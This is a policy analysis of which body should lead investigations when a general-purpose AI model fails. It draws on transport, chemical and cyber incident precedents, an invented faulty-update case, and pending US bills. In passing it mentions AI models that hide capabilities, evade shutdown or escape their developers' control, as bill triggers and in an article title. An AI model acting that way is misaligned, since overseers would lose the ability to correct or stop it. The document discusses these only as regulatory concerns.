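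The rule has well-known drawbacks. A company can influence who leads by choosing where to base itself, and many large US technology firms have chosen Ireland, whose authority has a very heavy caseload as a result. Cases such as the WhatsApp inquiry, which began in 2018, can take years. In 2025 the EU adopted procedural rules with deadlines for future investigations. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, which is why Italy's regulator could restrict ChatGPT on its own in March 2023, before OpenAI set up its European base in Dublin.

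The AI Office has more freedom than a lead authority under the GDPR. It must notify the national authority concerned before it restricts or withdraws a system, and it must consult national authorities where appropriate, but they have no vote and cannot send the decision to a board. This is quicker and avoids disputes between 27 regulators. But if the AI Office decides a breach is exempt research, or lacks the staff to pursue it, a national authority can only ask it to reconsider and cannot take over the case under the AI Act. Under the GDPR, an authority that disagrees with a lead's draft decision can at least force a vote.

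Each arrangement applies within only one kind of law. The GDPR made Ireland the lead on Grok's use of personal data, but not on the criminal case in Paris or the Commission's case about online platforms. Britain is outside the system, so the ICO had to open its own investigation into the same company.

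## How do other fields settle which investigator leads?

The GDPR settles which privacy regulator leads, but not whether that regulator or a prosecutor gets the evidence first. Investigators of transport accidents, chemical explosions and cyberattacks have had to share evidence with bodies that wanted it for another purpose. Congress wrote a rule for handing over investigations of transport accidents that may be crimes, and created an independent board for chemical accidents. The NTSB and the Coast Guard divide investigations of shipping accidents by written agreement. The Biden administration set up a board to review cyberattacks, and the board depended on companies' cooperation. Britain has passed a law providing for inspectors who will deal only with automated vehicles.

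### When a transport accident may be a crime

Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB must hand its priority over other federal agencies to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, decides that the circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused an accident. The NTSB can still continue its own investigation. If a federal law enforcement agency notifies the NTSB that it suspects such a crime, the NTSB must make sure the evidence is preserved.

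Congress added this rule in 2000 and gave the FBI and the NTSB a year to rewrite an agreement they had signed in 1977. The agencies had clashed over TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in 1996. The FBI spent 16 months looking for evidence of a bomb or missile and found none. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI led and the NTSB gave technical help, but nobody would have disputed the FBI's lead in that case.

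The rule clearly states who decides and what they must decide, and the agency that loses priority can continue investigating. But it covers only intentional crimes and federal agencies. Most prosecutions over accidents are for recklessness or negligence, and state or county prosecutors usually bring them.

The NTSB and the local police investigated the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, at the same time, and neither had to hand anything over to the other. On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software hit her as she walked across a road. Uber's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat and had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

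The police and the NTSB both found that Vasquez had been distracted. She told the NTSB that she had been watching the car's display, but the police obtained records from the streaming service Hulu showing that a programme had been playing on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also examined the company and the state, and learned that Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in 18 months, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Three Arizona bodies told the NTSB they had collected no safety information from companies testing driverless cars. The NTSB recommended that states require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before they allow such tests, Nation Thailand reported.

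Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment. The NTSB does not assess criminal liability and could not have made anyone charge Uber, but the prosecutors decided without its full analysis of how Uber had supervised its operators. Both investigators got the evidence they needed in Tempe, and the poor timing did more harm than any rivalry between them.

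### Two agencies and one ship

The U.S. Code does not include major marine casualties in the list of accidents where the NTSB's investigation has priority. The Coast Guard also investigates these casualties, and because it inspects ships, an accident may raise questions about its own work. In 2000 Congress told the two agencies to clarify when the NTSB would lead, and to set standards for identifying accidents that raise significant issues about the Coast Guard's safety functions.

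A 2002 agreement between the US Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the NTSB "the right to elect to lead" when an accident had put many lives or a great deal of property at risk, according to the NTSB. One criterion for a major accident was the loss of six or more lives, which is easy to apply on the first day, before anyone knows the cause. The agencies updated the agreement in June 2021, drawing on joint investigations such as those of the cargo ship *El Faro* and the dive boat *Conception*, Marine Link (2021) reported.

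*El Faro* sank in a hurricane in October 2015 with all 33 people aboard. The Coast Guard held formal hearings at which NTSB investigators also questioned witnesses, and each agency then wrote its own report. NHTSA and the NTSB could have worked this way after the Tesla crash in Williston.

An agreement of this type depends on both sides having something to lose. The NTSB and the Coast Guard repeatedly investigate ship accidents together, each has its own legal powers, and Congress ordered them to agree. They also settled the terms before any particular accident. Investigators who negotiated during a Texas emergency did much worse.

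### The explosion in West, Texas

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is an independent federal agency that Congress modelled on the NTSB. It investigates accidental releases of hazardous substances and recommends changes, but it cannot regulate. In 2013 it had about 42 employees and a budget of $10.6 million, according to its chair at the time (Moure-Eraso, 2013, *Testimony of Rafael Moure-Eraso*). The law requires it to investigate any release that kills a member of the public and to coordinate with other safety agencies. Congress did not give it the priority over other agencies that the NTSB has.

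On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser store in the town of West set off its stock of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The CSB sent 18 investigators and technical experts within a day. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), a federal law enforcement agency, took control of the site with the Texas fire marshal's office and kept it for a month. In a letter to a Senate committee chair, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2013) described what followed:

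- The ATF and the fire marshal's office maintained that this was exclusively a criminal investigation and that there could be only one report.
- To get limited access to the site, the CSB had to agree not to interview witnesses, and almost three weeks passed before it could start.
- When its first witness arrived on 7 May, four armed agents took him away for about four hours.
- A written agreement of 4 May let the CSB take its own chemical samples. The ATF nevertheless removed chemical evidence, and it refused CSB staff access after 13 May.
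- The ATF measured the crater, stopped the CSB from measuring it and then dug it up.

This is the CSB's account, written to win a senator's help. But its main complaint is hard to dismiss, because the ATF's own figures show it had spent about $500,000 on heavy equipment to excavate the scene. The ATF had reason to consider arson before ruling it out, and it was the lead federal agency at the site, according to Government Executive's *Despite Turf Fight, Chemical Board Continues Probe of Texas Explosion* (2013). The CSB wrote that it knew of no affirmative evidence of a deliberate act. Under the NTSB's rule, safety investigators would have kept priority unless the Attorney General found some indication of such an act, but in West, Texas, the ATF's suspicion was enough to displace them.

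On 26 April, nine days after the explosion, the deputy attorney general pledged cooperation to the CSB's chairman, but this did not help much either. By mid-May, the state's assistant fire marshal was refusing to release the collected evidence because of the criminal investigation.

The lost evidence mattered less to the CSB's recommendations than to its explanation of the blast. The crater and the chemical samples could have helped show why the ammonium nitrate detonated. But the CSB could establish without them that Texas had no statewide fire code and that a school stood a few hundred feet from the store. In June, Moure-Eraso told the Senate that a patchwork of rules governed the storage of ammonium nitrate. The CSB had recommended in 2002 that the Environmental Protection Agency extend its accident-prevention programme to reactive chemicals, which include ammonium nitrate, but the agency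 had not done so.

The ATF announced in 2016 that someone had set the fire deliberately, but it named no suspect. Confined Space, a blog on workplace safety, reported continuing doubts about that finding and argued that it gave the Trump administration an excuse to roll back chemical safety rules. A criminal finding can therefore influence safety policy even without a trial, which is a good reason to let a second body examine the evidence.

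### Transocean's challenge

The CSB also had to go to court to prove that it could investigate the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On 20 April 2010, a blowout on the drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began a vast oil spill. The CSB sent the rig's owner, Transocean, five subpoenas for answers and records, including the company's internal investigation. Other companies, including BP, cooperated, according to *Statement by CSB Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso*. Transocean did not fully comply and resisted for nearly three years before a court ordered it to hand over the documents, according to ISHN's *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB* (2013).

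Transocean argued on two grounds that the CSB lacked jurisdiction. The CSB may investigate a release only from a "stationary source", and Transocean argued that the rig was a vessel, which moves. The law also bars the CSB from investigating marine oil spills "which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate", with a comma before "which". Transocean read the comma to mean that the NTSB was authorized to investigate all marine oil spills, so the CSB could investigate none.

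Reavley (2014), writing for a 2–1 majority of the appeals court in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, rejected both arguments. The rig had held a fixed position over the well for about two months, so it was part of a stationary drilling installation. The ban covered only spills that the NTSB could investigate, and the NTSB could not investigate this one because the rig had not been transporting anything. The dissenting judge thought that a vessel could not be a stationary source.

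The ruling came four years and five months after the blowout. The same law had tried to prevent such confusion by requiring an agreement that made the NTSB "the lead agency for the investigation of releases which are transportation related". That wording settles who leads when both bodies have jurisdiction, but not whether an accident belongs in the category when a company disputes it. If Transocean had won, the CSB would have had to abandon its investigation.

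### A review board that depended on goodwill

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in 2021, and it began work in 2022. Its members came from government and the security industry, and it reviewed major cyberattacks to learn lessons from them. It had no power to compel evidence. In 2023, the Biden administration asked Congress to give the board limited subpoena power, but Congress did not do so.

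In 2023, hackers linked to China read the emails of senior US officials through Microsoft's email service. In its 2024 report, the US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate (quoted in Schneier on Security, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, 2024). Microsoft had failed to detect the theft of a critical cryptographic key and learned of the intrusion from a customer (Rosenzweig, *Quo iisti CSRB?*, 2026).

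The board also found that Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key and later realised it was wrong. Microsoft told the board so in November 2023 but did not correct its public statement until March 2024. The board had no power to punish, unlike the regulators who punished Cruise for leaving out facts, but it got the correction by asking repeatedly. Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, since the US government is a major customer. The government also had some evidence of its own, because the hackers had stolen from it.

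The board's weakness was that the executive branch controlled what it did. Biden's order had told it to start with the 2020 SolarWinds hack, which had reached several federal agencies, but it began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool. People involved in setting up the board later wrote in Lawfare that the order gave too little guidance on which incidents deserved a review. Some board members also worked for companies that competed with those it might examine.

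In January 2025, days into President Donald Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). The acting secretary's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The board had taken a few years to work out how to run an investigation, and it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign that had penetrated at least nine US telecoms companies. One dismissed member said the review was at an early stage, and a former member expected any successors to start almost from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

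A month later, the deputy secretary told senators that the department would restore the board "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. It had not done so by 20 November 2026, when Rosenzweig complained that nobody independent could explain a run of outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase. The board never finished its review of Salt Typhoon. Two groups of lawmakers have since proposed new boards that would also cover AI (Johnson, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, 2026; DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series*, 2026).

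### Britain's inspectors for automated vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for investigators before automated vehicles are in general use. The transport secretary appoints inspectors to identify and reduce the risks from these vehicles. Under the Act, their purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. They have legal powers to gather evidence, so they do not need a carmaker's consent. Regulators handle enforcement separately and can fine a company or suspend the authorisation that lets its cars drive themselves.

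The Act partly avoids the kind of dispute seen in Transocean, because a car either has an authorisation or does not. An inspector would not have to show that a company's software counts as "driving". But the same minister authorises the cars and appoints the inspectors, who may find it awkward to conclude that the minister should not have authorised a car.

Britain has settled who will investigate, but the inspectors have probably not investigated anything yet, so there is no record to judge the arrangement by. In 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for putting the full Act into effect, and it allowed pilots of driverless taxis to begin earlier. The police would have the main responsibility for investigating a serious crash during a pilot, as they would have had before the Act.

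### Which features made a difference

Early access mattered most where the evidence could disappear. Transocean's refusal delayed the CSB by years, but the documents still existed at the end. In West, nobody could restore the crater. Records of an AI system's behaviour may be more like the crater, because a company can delete them while making its systems safe, as OpenAI may have done in July 2026. An order to preserve them can come before the agencies settle who should lead.

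Investigators needed the power to compel less often than one might expect. BP cooperated with the CSB, and Microsoft cooperated with a board that could not force it to. But a voluntary system depends on every company being willing, and without subpoenas the CSB would have had no way to compel Transocean. Investigators also need clear jurisdiction, or a company can spend years contesting their authority to issue the subpoena.

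The value of protecting what witnesses say is harder to judge. US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits, but a driver who talks to its investigators gets no general protection from prosecution. British air accident investigators can offer more protection. After a display aircraft crashed at Shoreham in 2015 and killed 11 people, the police asked the High Court for the investigators' records. The court released the cockpit film but not the pilot's statements to the investigators. This division is sensible, because the film would have existed without the pilot's cooperation and the statements might not have. But none of the American cases shows that a witness stayed silent for lack of such protection, and Vasquez spoke to the NTSB without it.

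Independence and secure funding determined whether an investigation could finish. The CSRB produced a tougher report on Microsoft than many regulators would have, but a memo was enough to end its next investigation. The CSB was established by statute, so it survived its dispute with the ATF and several proposals to abolish it during Trump's first term. Its independence did not guarantee speed, however. In 2013 it had a backlog of cases and could hardly hire because of budget cuts. A statute also does not fully protect board members. In 2025 Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

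## Should one body lead the investigation of failures in general-purpose models?

The boards and agreements in other fields mostly deal with one ship, one chemical plant or one hacked company at a time. A fault in a general-purpose model can hurt people in several industries in the same week, through seemingly unrelated products. Since July 2026, members of Congress have introduced several bills that would change who is told about AI failures, who must keep the evidence and who can act. A hypothetical case helps show how much difference the bills would make.

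### One faulty update

Suppose a developer updates its language model on 1 March. When a record contains both an old figure and a corrected one, the new version occasionally uses the old one, which spoils about one answer in 2,000. Three products run on the model:

- Software in 30 hospitals calculates drug doses, about 200 a day in each. Sometimes it uses a patient's old weight.
- A bank's assistant assesses 40,000 loan applications in two weeks. It wrongly refuses 20 people because it uses an income figure that they have since corrected.
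- A carmaker's voice assistant sets the cruise control. A driver asks for 70 mph, then changes his mind and asks for 50. The car stays at 70 and leaves the road on a bend, and the driver is badly hurt.

On 15 March the developer releases another version, which happens to remove the fault. By then the hospitals' software has produced 42 wrong doses. Nurses and pharmacists have caught most of them, but two patients have died.

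Under present US law, a different authority would hear about each harm, if any did:

| Harm | Who hears about it | Who could demand the developer's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | The FDA, if the software counts as a medical device, and in some states a health agency | The FDA can inspect the software maker, but probably not the developer |
| Refused loans | The applicants | Perhaps a bank regulator |
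| Car crash | NHTSA, if the car was also steering itself | NHTSA or the NTSB, by subpoena |
| The faulty update | Probably nobody | The FTC or a state attorney general, if either suspected deception |

Hospitals have ten working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer about a death that a medical device may have caused, and manufacturers generally have 30 days to report. But some software that only advises clinicians is not a device under federal law, and a hospital can't report software it doesn't suspect. The bank must tell refused applicants why, at least if they ask, and it has no general duty to tell a regulator that it wrongly refused people. Bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but it is less clear whether they can examine a developer whose model the bank's supplier bought. The car crash gives investigators the best access to the developer,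 although it did less harm than the wrong doses.

The developer would probably not have to report the fault to anyone. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way California does. The closest category in that definition, a loss of control that causes death or injury, hardly describes a model that misreads a number during an assigned task. Even when these laws apply, the report must include little more than the date of the incident and a brief summary.

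Probably nobody outside the developer would see the common cause. Each hospital had only one or two wrong doses in a fortnight, which its staff could easily mistake for typing errors. People also tend to complain to the company they dealt with directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. The developer might therefore receive three unrelated support requests from three software firms. If it deletes its logs after 30 days, as Anthropic did by default in 2025, the record of a fatal calculation could be gone before the software maker's report to the FDA is due.

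### A board that assigns no blame

In September 2026, a group of experts called for a new federal agency, modelled on the NTSB, that could compel documents and testimony (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). The bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November, after a series of technology outages. Its sponsors also proposed safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies, DiMolfetta reported. The package seems aimed at outages and hacks, so the board might pay little attention to a harm such as a dosing error.

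A board with subpoena power could get the hospitals' records and both versions of the model, run the same cases through each version and show that the update introduced the fault. Its report would also alert other users of the model, such as an insurer that had not noticed its own errors. Wei and Heim find that people are more willing to report to a body that cannot punish them, and that regulators sometimes have an incentive not to seek reports that could embarrass them.

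The board would still depend on someone telling it about the problem, so it would probably start with the two deaths and might never hear about the loans. It also could not force the developer to act. After a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the NTSB made 33 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It rated the FAA's responses to 11 of them unacceptable, including the response to its call to require a system called ADS-B In (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). If a government agency can resist recommendations after a disaster of that size, a company facing two deaths in different hospitals could probably do so too.

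### A regulator that can shut models down

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow a model, restrict access to it, suspend it or shut it down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to build in the ability to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). It would generally cover models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A company that ignored an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

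In the invented case, the department would probably have no grounds to act. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists triggers that include at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, and a model that hides its capabilities or evades shutdown. Two deaths and 20 refused loans fall well short. If the fault had killed ten people and were still active, the department could stop it within hours, which a no-blame board could not do. But a complete shutdown would take the software away from hospitals that relied on it, which might cause more errors for a while, so the option to restrict or slow the model instead is important.

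The bill's most useful provision for investigators is the duty to keep forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (the automatic record of how a system ran). For the first two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI alone decided what to keep. The duty matters most in the first days, when nobody yet knows how serious an incident is. But if it covers only incidents that a company must report, the developer in the invented case could delete everything.

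Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. The hypothetical case gives that worry some support, because a law written to deal with escaping agents would do little about a model that gets numbers wrong.

The FRONTIER Act also targets catastrophes. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced it on 23 July with four other sponsors. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

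The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. The model must pose a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by helping someone make a weapon, by evading control, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as assault or theft. A miscalculated dose fits none of these, so the Secretary could not act even if the fault had killed hundreds. The bill's definitions also do not specify whether errors in 30 hospitals would count as one incident or many.

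The reporting rules are broader than the power to act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that three of the four types of reportable incident require no harm, including a developer's loss of control over its model. The Hugging Face breach would therefore probably have been reportable. The dosing fault would not have been, because nobody stole the model and it did not escape or deceive its developer.

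A regulator that approves models before release would know them better than an emergency authority, but it would be a poor choice to investigate a failure because it would be examining a model it had approved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* notes that Anthropic has proposed a testing regime like the FAA's. Aviation avoids this conflict of interest by leaving accident investigations to the NTSB.

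### Sector regulators sharing one technical team

Another option is for regulators to keep their own cases but send questions about models to one group of engineers. CAISI would be a good place for this group, since it already tests advanced models. In the invented case, the FDA would ask the engineers why the hospital software used an old weight, and NHTSA would ask why the car stayed at 70 mph. The engineers would be the first people outside the developer with a reason to compare the two cases. They could then suggest that bank regulators check for the same fault.

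For this to work, someone has to send the reports to the right place. Wei and Heim describe the National Response Center, a single contact point run by the Coast Guard that takes reports of many kinds of accident. It passes reports of railroad accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration, for example, and reports of pollution to the Environmental Protection Agency. With a similar service for AI, a hospital would not have to work out which agency deals with language models.

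The Secure AI Development Act comes closest to giving one body this role. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on 21 July, and AIP's bill tracker, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would let companies, public bodies, campaigners and researchers voluntarily report AI incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST would give reports about the same incident a single identifier, look for causal factors, including the AI system involved, and publish a database.

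This is probably the only one of the four bills that would require anyone to report any part of the invented case to the government because an AI was involved. Its definition of a safety incident covers danger to life, health, property or the environment, so the wrong doses and the crash would qualify, but the refused loans might not. NIST could connect two reports that named the same model, but the hospital and the carmaker would have to know which model was inside their products.

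Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA, has received more than two million reports since 1975, partly because it removes reporters' identities and the FAA generally cannot use the reports for enforcement. NASA also runs a similar scheme for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, according to Wei and Heim. They doubt that competing AI developers would be as forthcoming as airline employees.

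Private auditors could also join the technical team. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have an annual audit. The largest would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. OpenAI supports the proposal for mandatory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers instead of having CAISI run all the tests, because adequate tests do not exist yet and researchers must develop them quickly.

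That argument is reasonable for testing but weaker for investigations. The developer would be paying the auditor, which might have to explain a fault it had missed. The largest developers' auditors would also be looking for catastrophic risks, so they could have no instruction to look for the dosing fault even if they had all the records needed to find it.

The technical team's main weakness would be its lack of power. The FDA could press the maker of the hospital software to fix its product, and NHTSA could press the carmaker, but neither could make the developer correct the model for everyone else. The engineers would also see only the information that the regulators consulting them could obtain and were allowed to share. Congress could solve much of this by letting the team demand records directly from developers.

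### A rule that names the lead authority

A law could also decide in advance who leads when a failure affects several sectors. None of the four bills appears to do this for ordinary model failures. The FRONTIER Act addresses a narrower case, making its emergency orders the only way a federal authority could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also bar states from creating new incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks, a provision its sponsors aimed at laws such as California's SB 53.

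In the invented case, if the authority for the worst harm led, the FDA would run an investigation that included a bank and a car. If the first authority to open a file led, NHTSA could be in charge because of a crash that killed nobody. A better rule would assign the investigation by component, as the EU's allocation partly does. Once two authorities traced harm to the same model, one designated body would investigate the model, and each authority would continue to investigate its own product.

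A rule like this imposes little burden and prevents arguments, but it takes effect only after someone notices that the cases share a model, which nobody has done in the hypothetical example.

### Comparing the four on the same event

| Design | Would it find the link? | Could it get the developer's records? | Could it stop the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-blame board | Only if reports from different sectors reached it | Yes, with subpoena power | No, it could only recommend |
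| Regulator with shutdown powers | Probably not, since the case falls below the bills' thresholds | Yes, if the incident qualified | Yes, if the incident qualified |
| Shared technical team | Probably, if two regulators consulted it | Only through other regulators, unless it had its own power | One product at a time |
| Rule naming a lead | No | Depends on who leads | Depends on who leads |

On this evidence, one body should probably lead the investigation of the model, while sector regulators continue to investigate their own products. The shared team is the most likely to find a common cause. If Congress gave it the power to demand records and a duty to publish, it would also have most of the advantages of a no-blame board.

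The body that leads the investigation should not also have the power to shut the model down. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. A developer that might lose its main product because of what it tells investigators has good reason to say as little as possible.

Congress has not come close to passing any of the four bills, and they will lapse if it does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, three senators were negotiating a separate bipartisan safety bill, and House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). The Democrats have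 since won the House. In November, 26 representatives, including seven Republicans, formed a caucus that plans to bring developers, outside experts and officials together after AI security incidents, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026).

### Objections to a single lead

**A central body could borrow any expertise it lacks on hospitals, banks or cars.** It could bring in pharmacists and bank examiners, as the NTSB borrows experts from the parties to an investigation. Once a pharmacist has identified a wrong dose, an engineer with access to the model can find out why it happened. The party system might work better here than it does for car crashes, because the hospital software's maker and the model's developer would each have reason to blame the other and so to check the other's account.

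**Legal protection for companies that cooperate may leave victims without a remedy, depending on what the law protects.** Under the rule for NTSB reports, the families of the two patients could cite the factual finding that the update used old weights, but would have to prove negligence themselves. The analyst Adam Thierer raised the opposite concern, that reporting incidents could expose companies to lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. A representative of the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, replied that a company that reported incidents and learned from them would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. A company that had ignored earlier reports would rightly be worse off.

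**Trade secrets and national security would limit what the body could publish.** NetChoice, an industry group, objected that an earlier draft of the Obernolte-Trahan bill put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Some secrecy is justified, since a report on the Hugging Face breach that included working attack code would help the next attacker. Publishing the dosing fault carries no such risk, because knowing that a model sometimes uses old figures does not help anyone exploit it. Wei and Heim similarly distinguish security vulnerabilities, which can be risky to share, from safety hazards, which others need to know about.

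The Secure AI Development Act handles this less well because it would require NIST to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident and to keep "those affected" anonymous. If that phrase includes the developer, a hospital reading the database might not learn that its supplier uses the faulty model. Too much secrecy can also keep authorities from helping one another. Some state laws restrict what states can share from companies' assessments of their internal use of models, and Arnold and Llerena want that information to reach federal officials who can act on it.

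**Politicians could control or abolish the body.** This is a realistic concern, since a single memo removed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board. Under the Kill Switch Act, a cabinet secretary would decide when to intervene. The FRONTIER Act has more safeguards. A developer could demand a hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. But those safeguards protect developers from too much intervention, and would not help if a Secretary declined to investigate a favoured company. A body that Congress created by statute, with fixed terms and its own budget, would be harder to pressure, though not immune. A select committee would be independent of the White House but could end with a change of majority.

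J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the earlier Obernolte-Trahan draft would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it. A mandate to investigate AI failures would also have little effect without staff to carry it out.

**There may be too many incidents to investigate.** Wei and Heim cite a study of one hospital in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Language models could lead to far more reports than a hospital does, most of them about trivial mistakes. But the NTSB does not investigate every road crash either, and this is usually not a problem as long as someone counts the rest. The Secure AI Development Act's database would prioritize incidents involving critical infrastructure, severe harm or widely used systems. An opinion article in Common Dreams suggests basing duties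 on what a system is allowed to do, such as whether it can run code or start a payment, because regulators can check this more easily than a model's general ability.

The number of sectors involved may be the best criterion for deciding when a failure needs a lead investigator. A sector regulator can deal with a chatbot's bad advice to one customer, but it has no way to follow the same fault into another industry. The invented case would meet this criterion even with only two deaths, as long as someone connected the reports.

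### How far the comparison with car crashes goes

The vehicle cases support parts of the argument for a lead investigator. A model update can spread a fault to every product that uses the model, much as a Waymo software release spread one across its fleet. The 2017 disagreement over Autopilot showed the value of a second body that had no decision of its own to defend. Cruise's private briefings after its crash show the risk of several authorities each depending on one company for evidence.

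The comparison is weaker for how an investigation begins. A crash has a place, a time and usually a recorder, and police arrive within minutes whether or not anyone suspects the software. The dosing fault was spread across 30 hospitals, so nobody would know there was anything to investigate until someone compared records from several places. Many of the people it harmed would never find out, since a refused borrower may believe the bank thought her income too low.

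For this reason, NHTSA's second Autopilot investigation is a better example to follow than the NTSB's study of the Williston crash. The NHTSA investigation found a pattern across hundreds of crashes that no single crash could have proved. Missing mileage data had earlier misled NHTSA about Autosteer. Investigators of an AI model would have the reverse problem, because the developer can count almost exactly how often customers used each version, but the harm is scattered among customers who may not have recorded it.

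A language model's fault can be hard to reproduce because the model can give different answers to the same question, and the developer may have replaced the version that failed. If the fault spoils one answer in 2,000, an investigator who tried 100 randomly chosen cases would have only about a 5% chance of seeing it, and would need about 6,000 cases for a 95% chance. But investigators can run 6,000 cases through a model in an afternoon, whereas they can't repeat a fatal crash 6,000 times with only the software changed. If they had the old version and the hospitals' records, they could probably establish the cause with more confidence than the NTSB can for a car crash.

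Investigators would need the old version, though. The federal rules on cars' event data recorders have no equivalent for language models. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve weights and telemetry, but apparently only for serious incidents at the largest companies. The Secure AI Development Act would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. That act does not clearly cover an update like the one on 1 March, and its purpose is security testing, not accident investigation. A duty to keep every released version for a year or two, along with short-term logs in a form that outsiders can read, would help any of the four designs. Without it, the faulty version might no longer exist when the investigation starts, even if the lead investigator has full legal powers.
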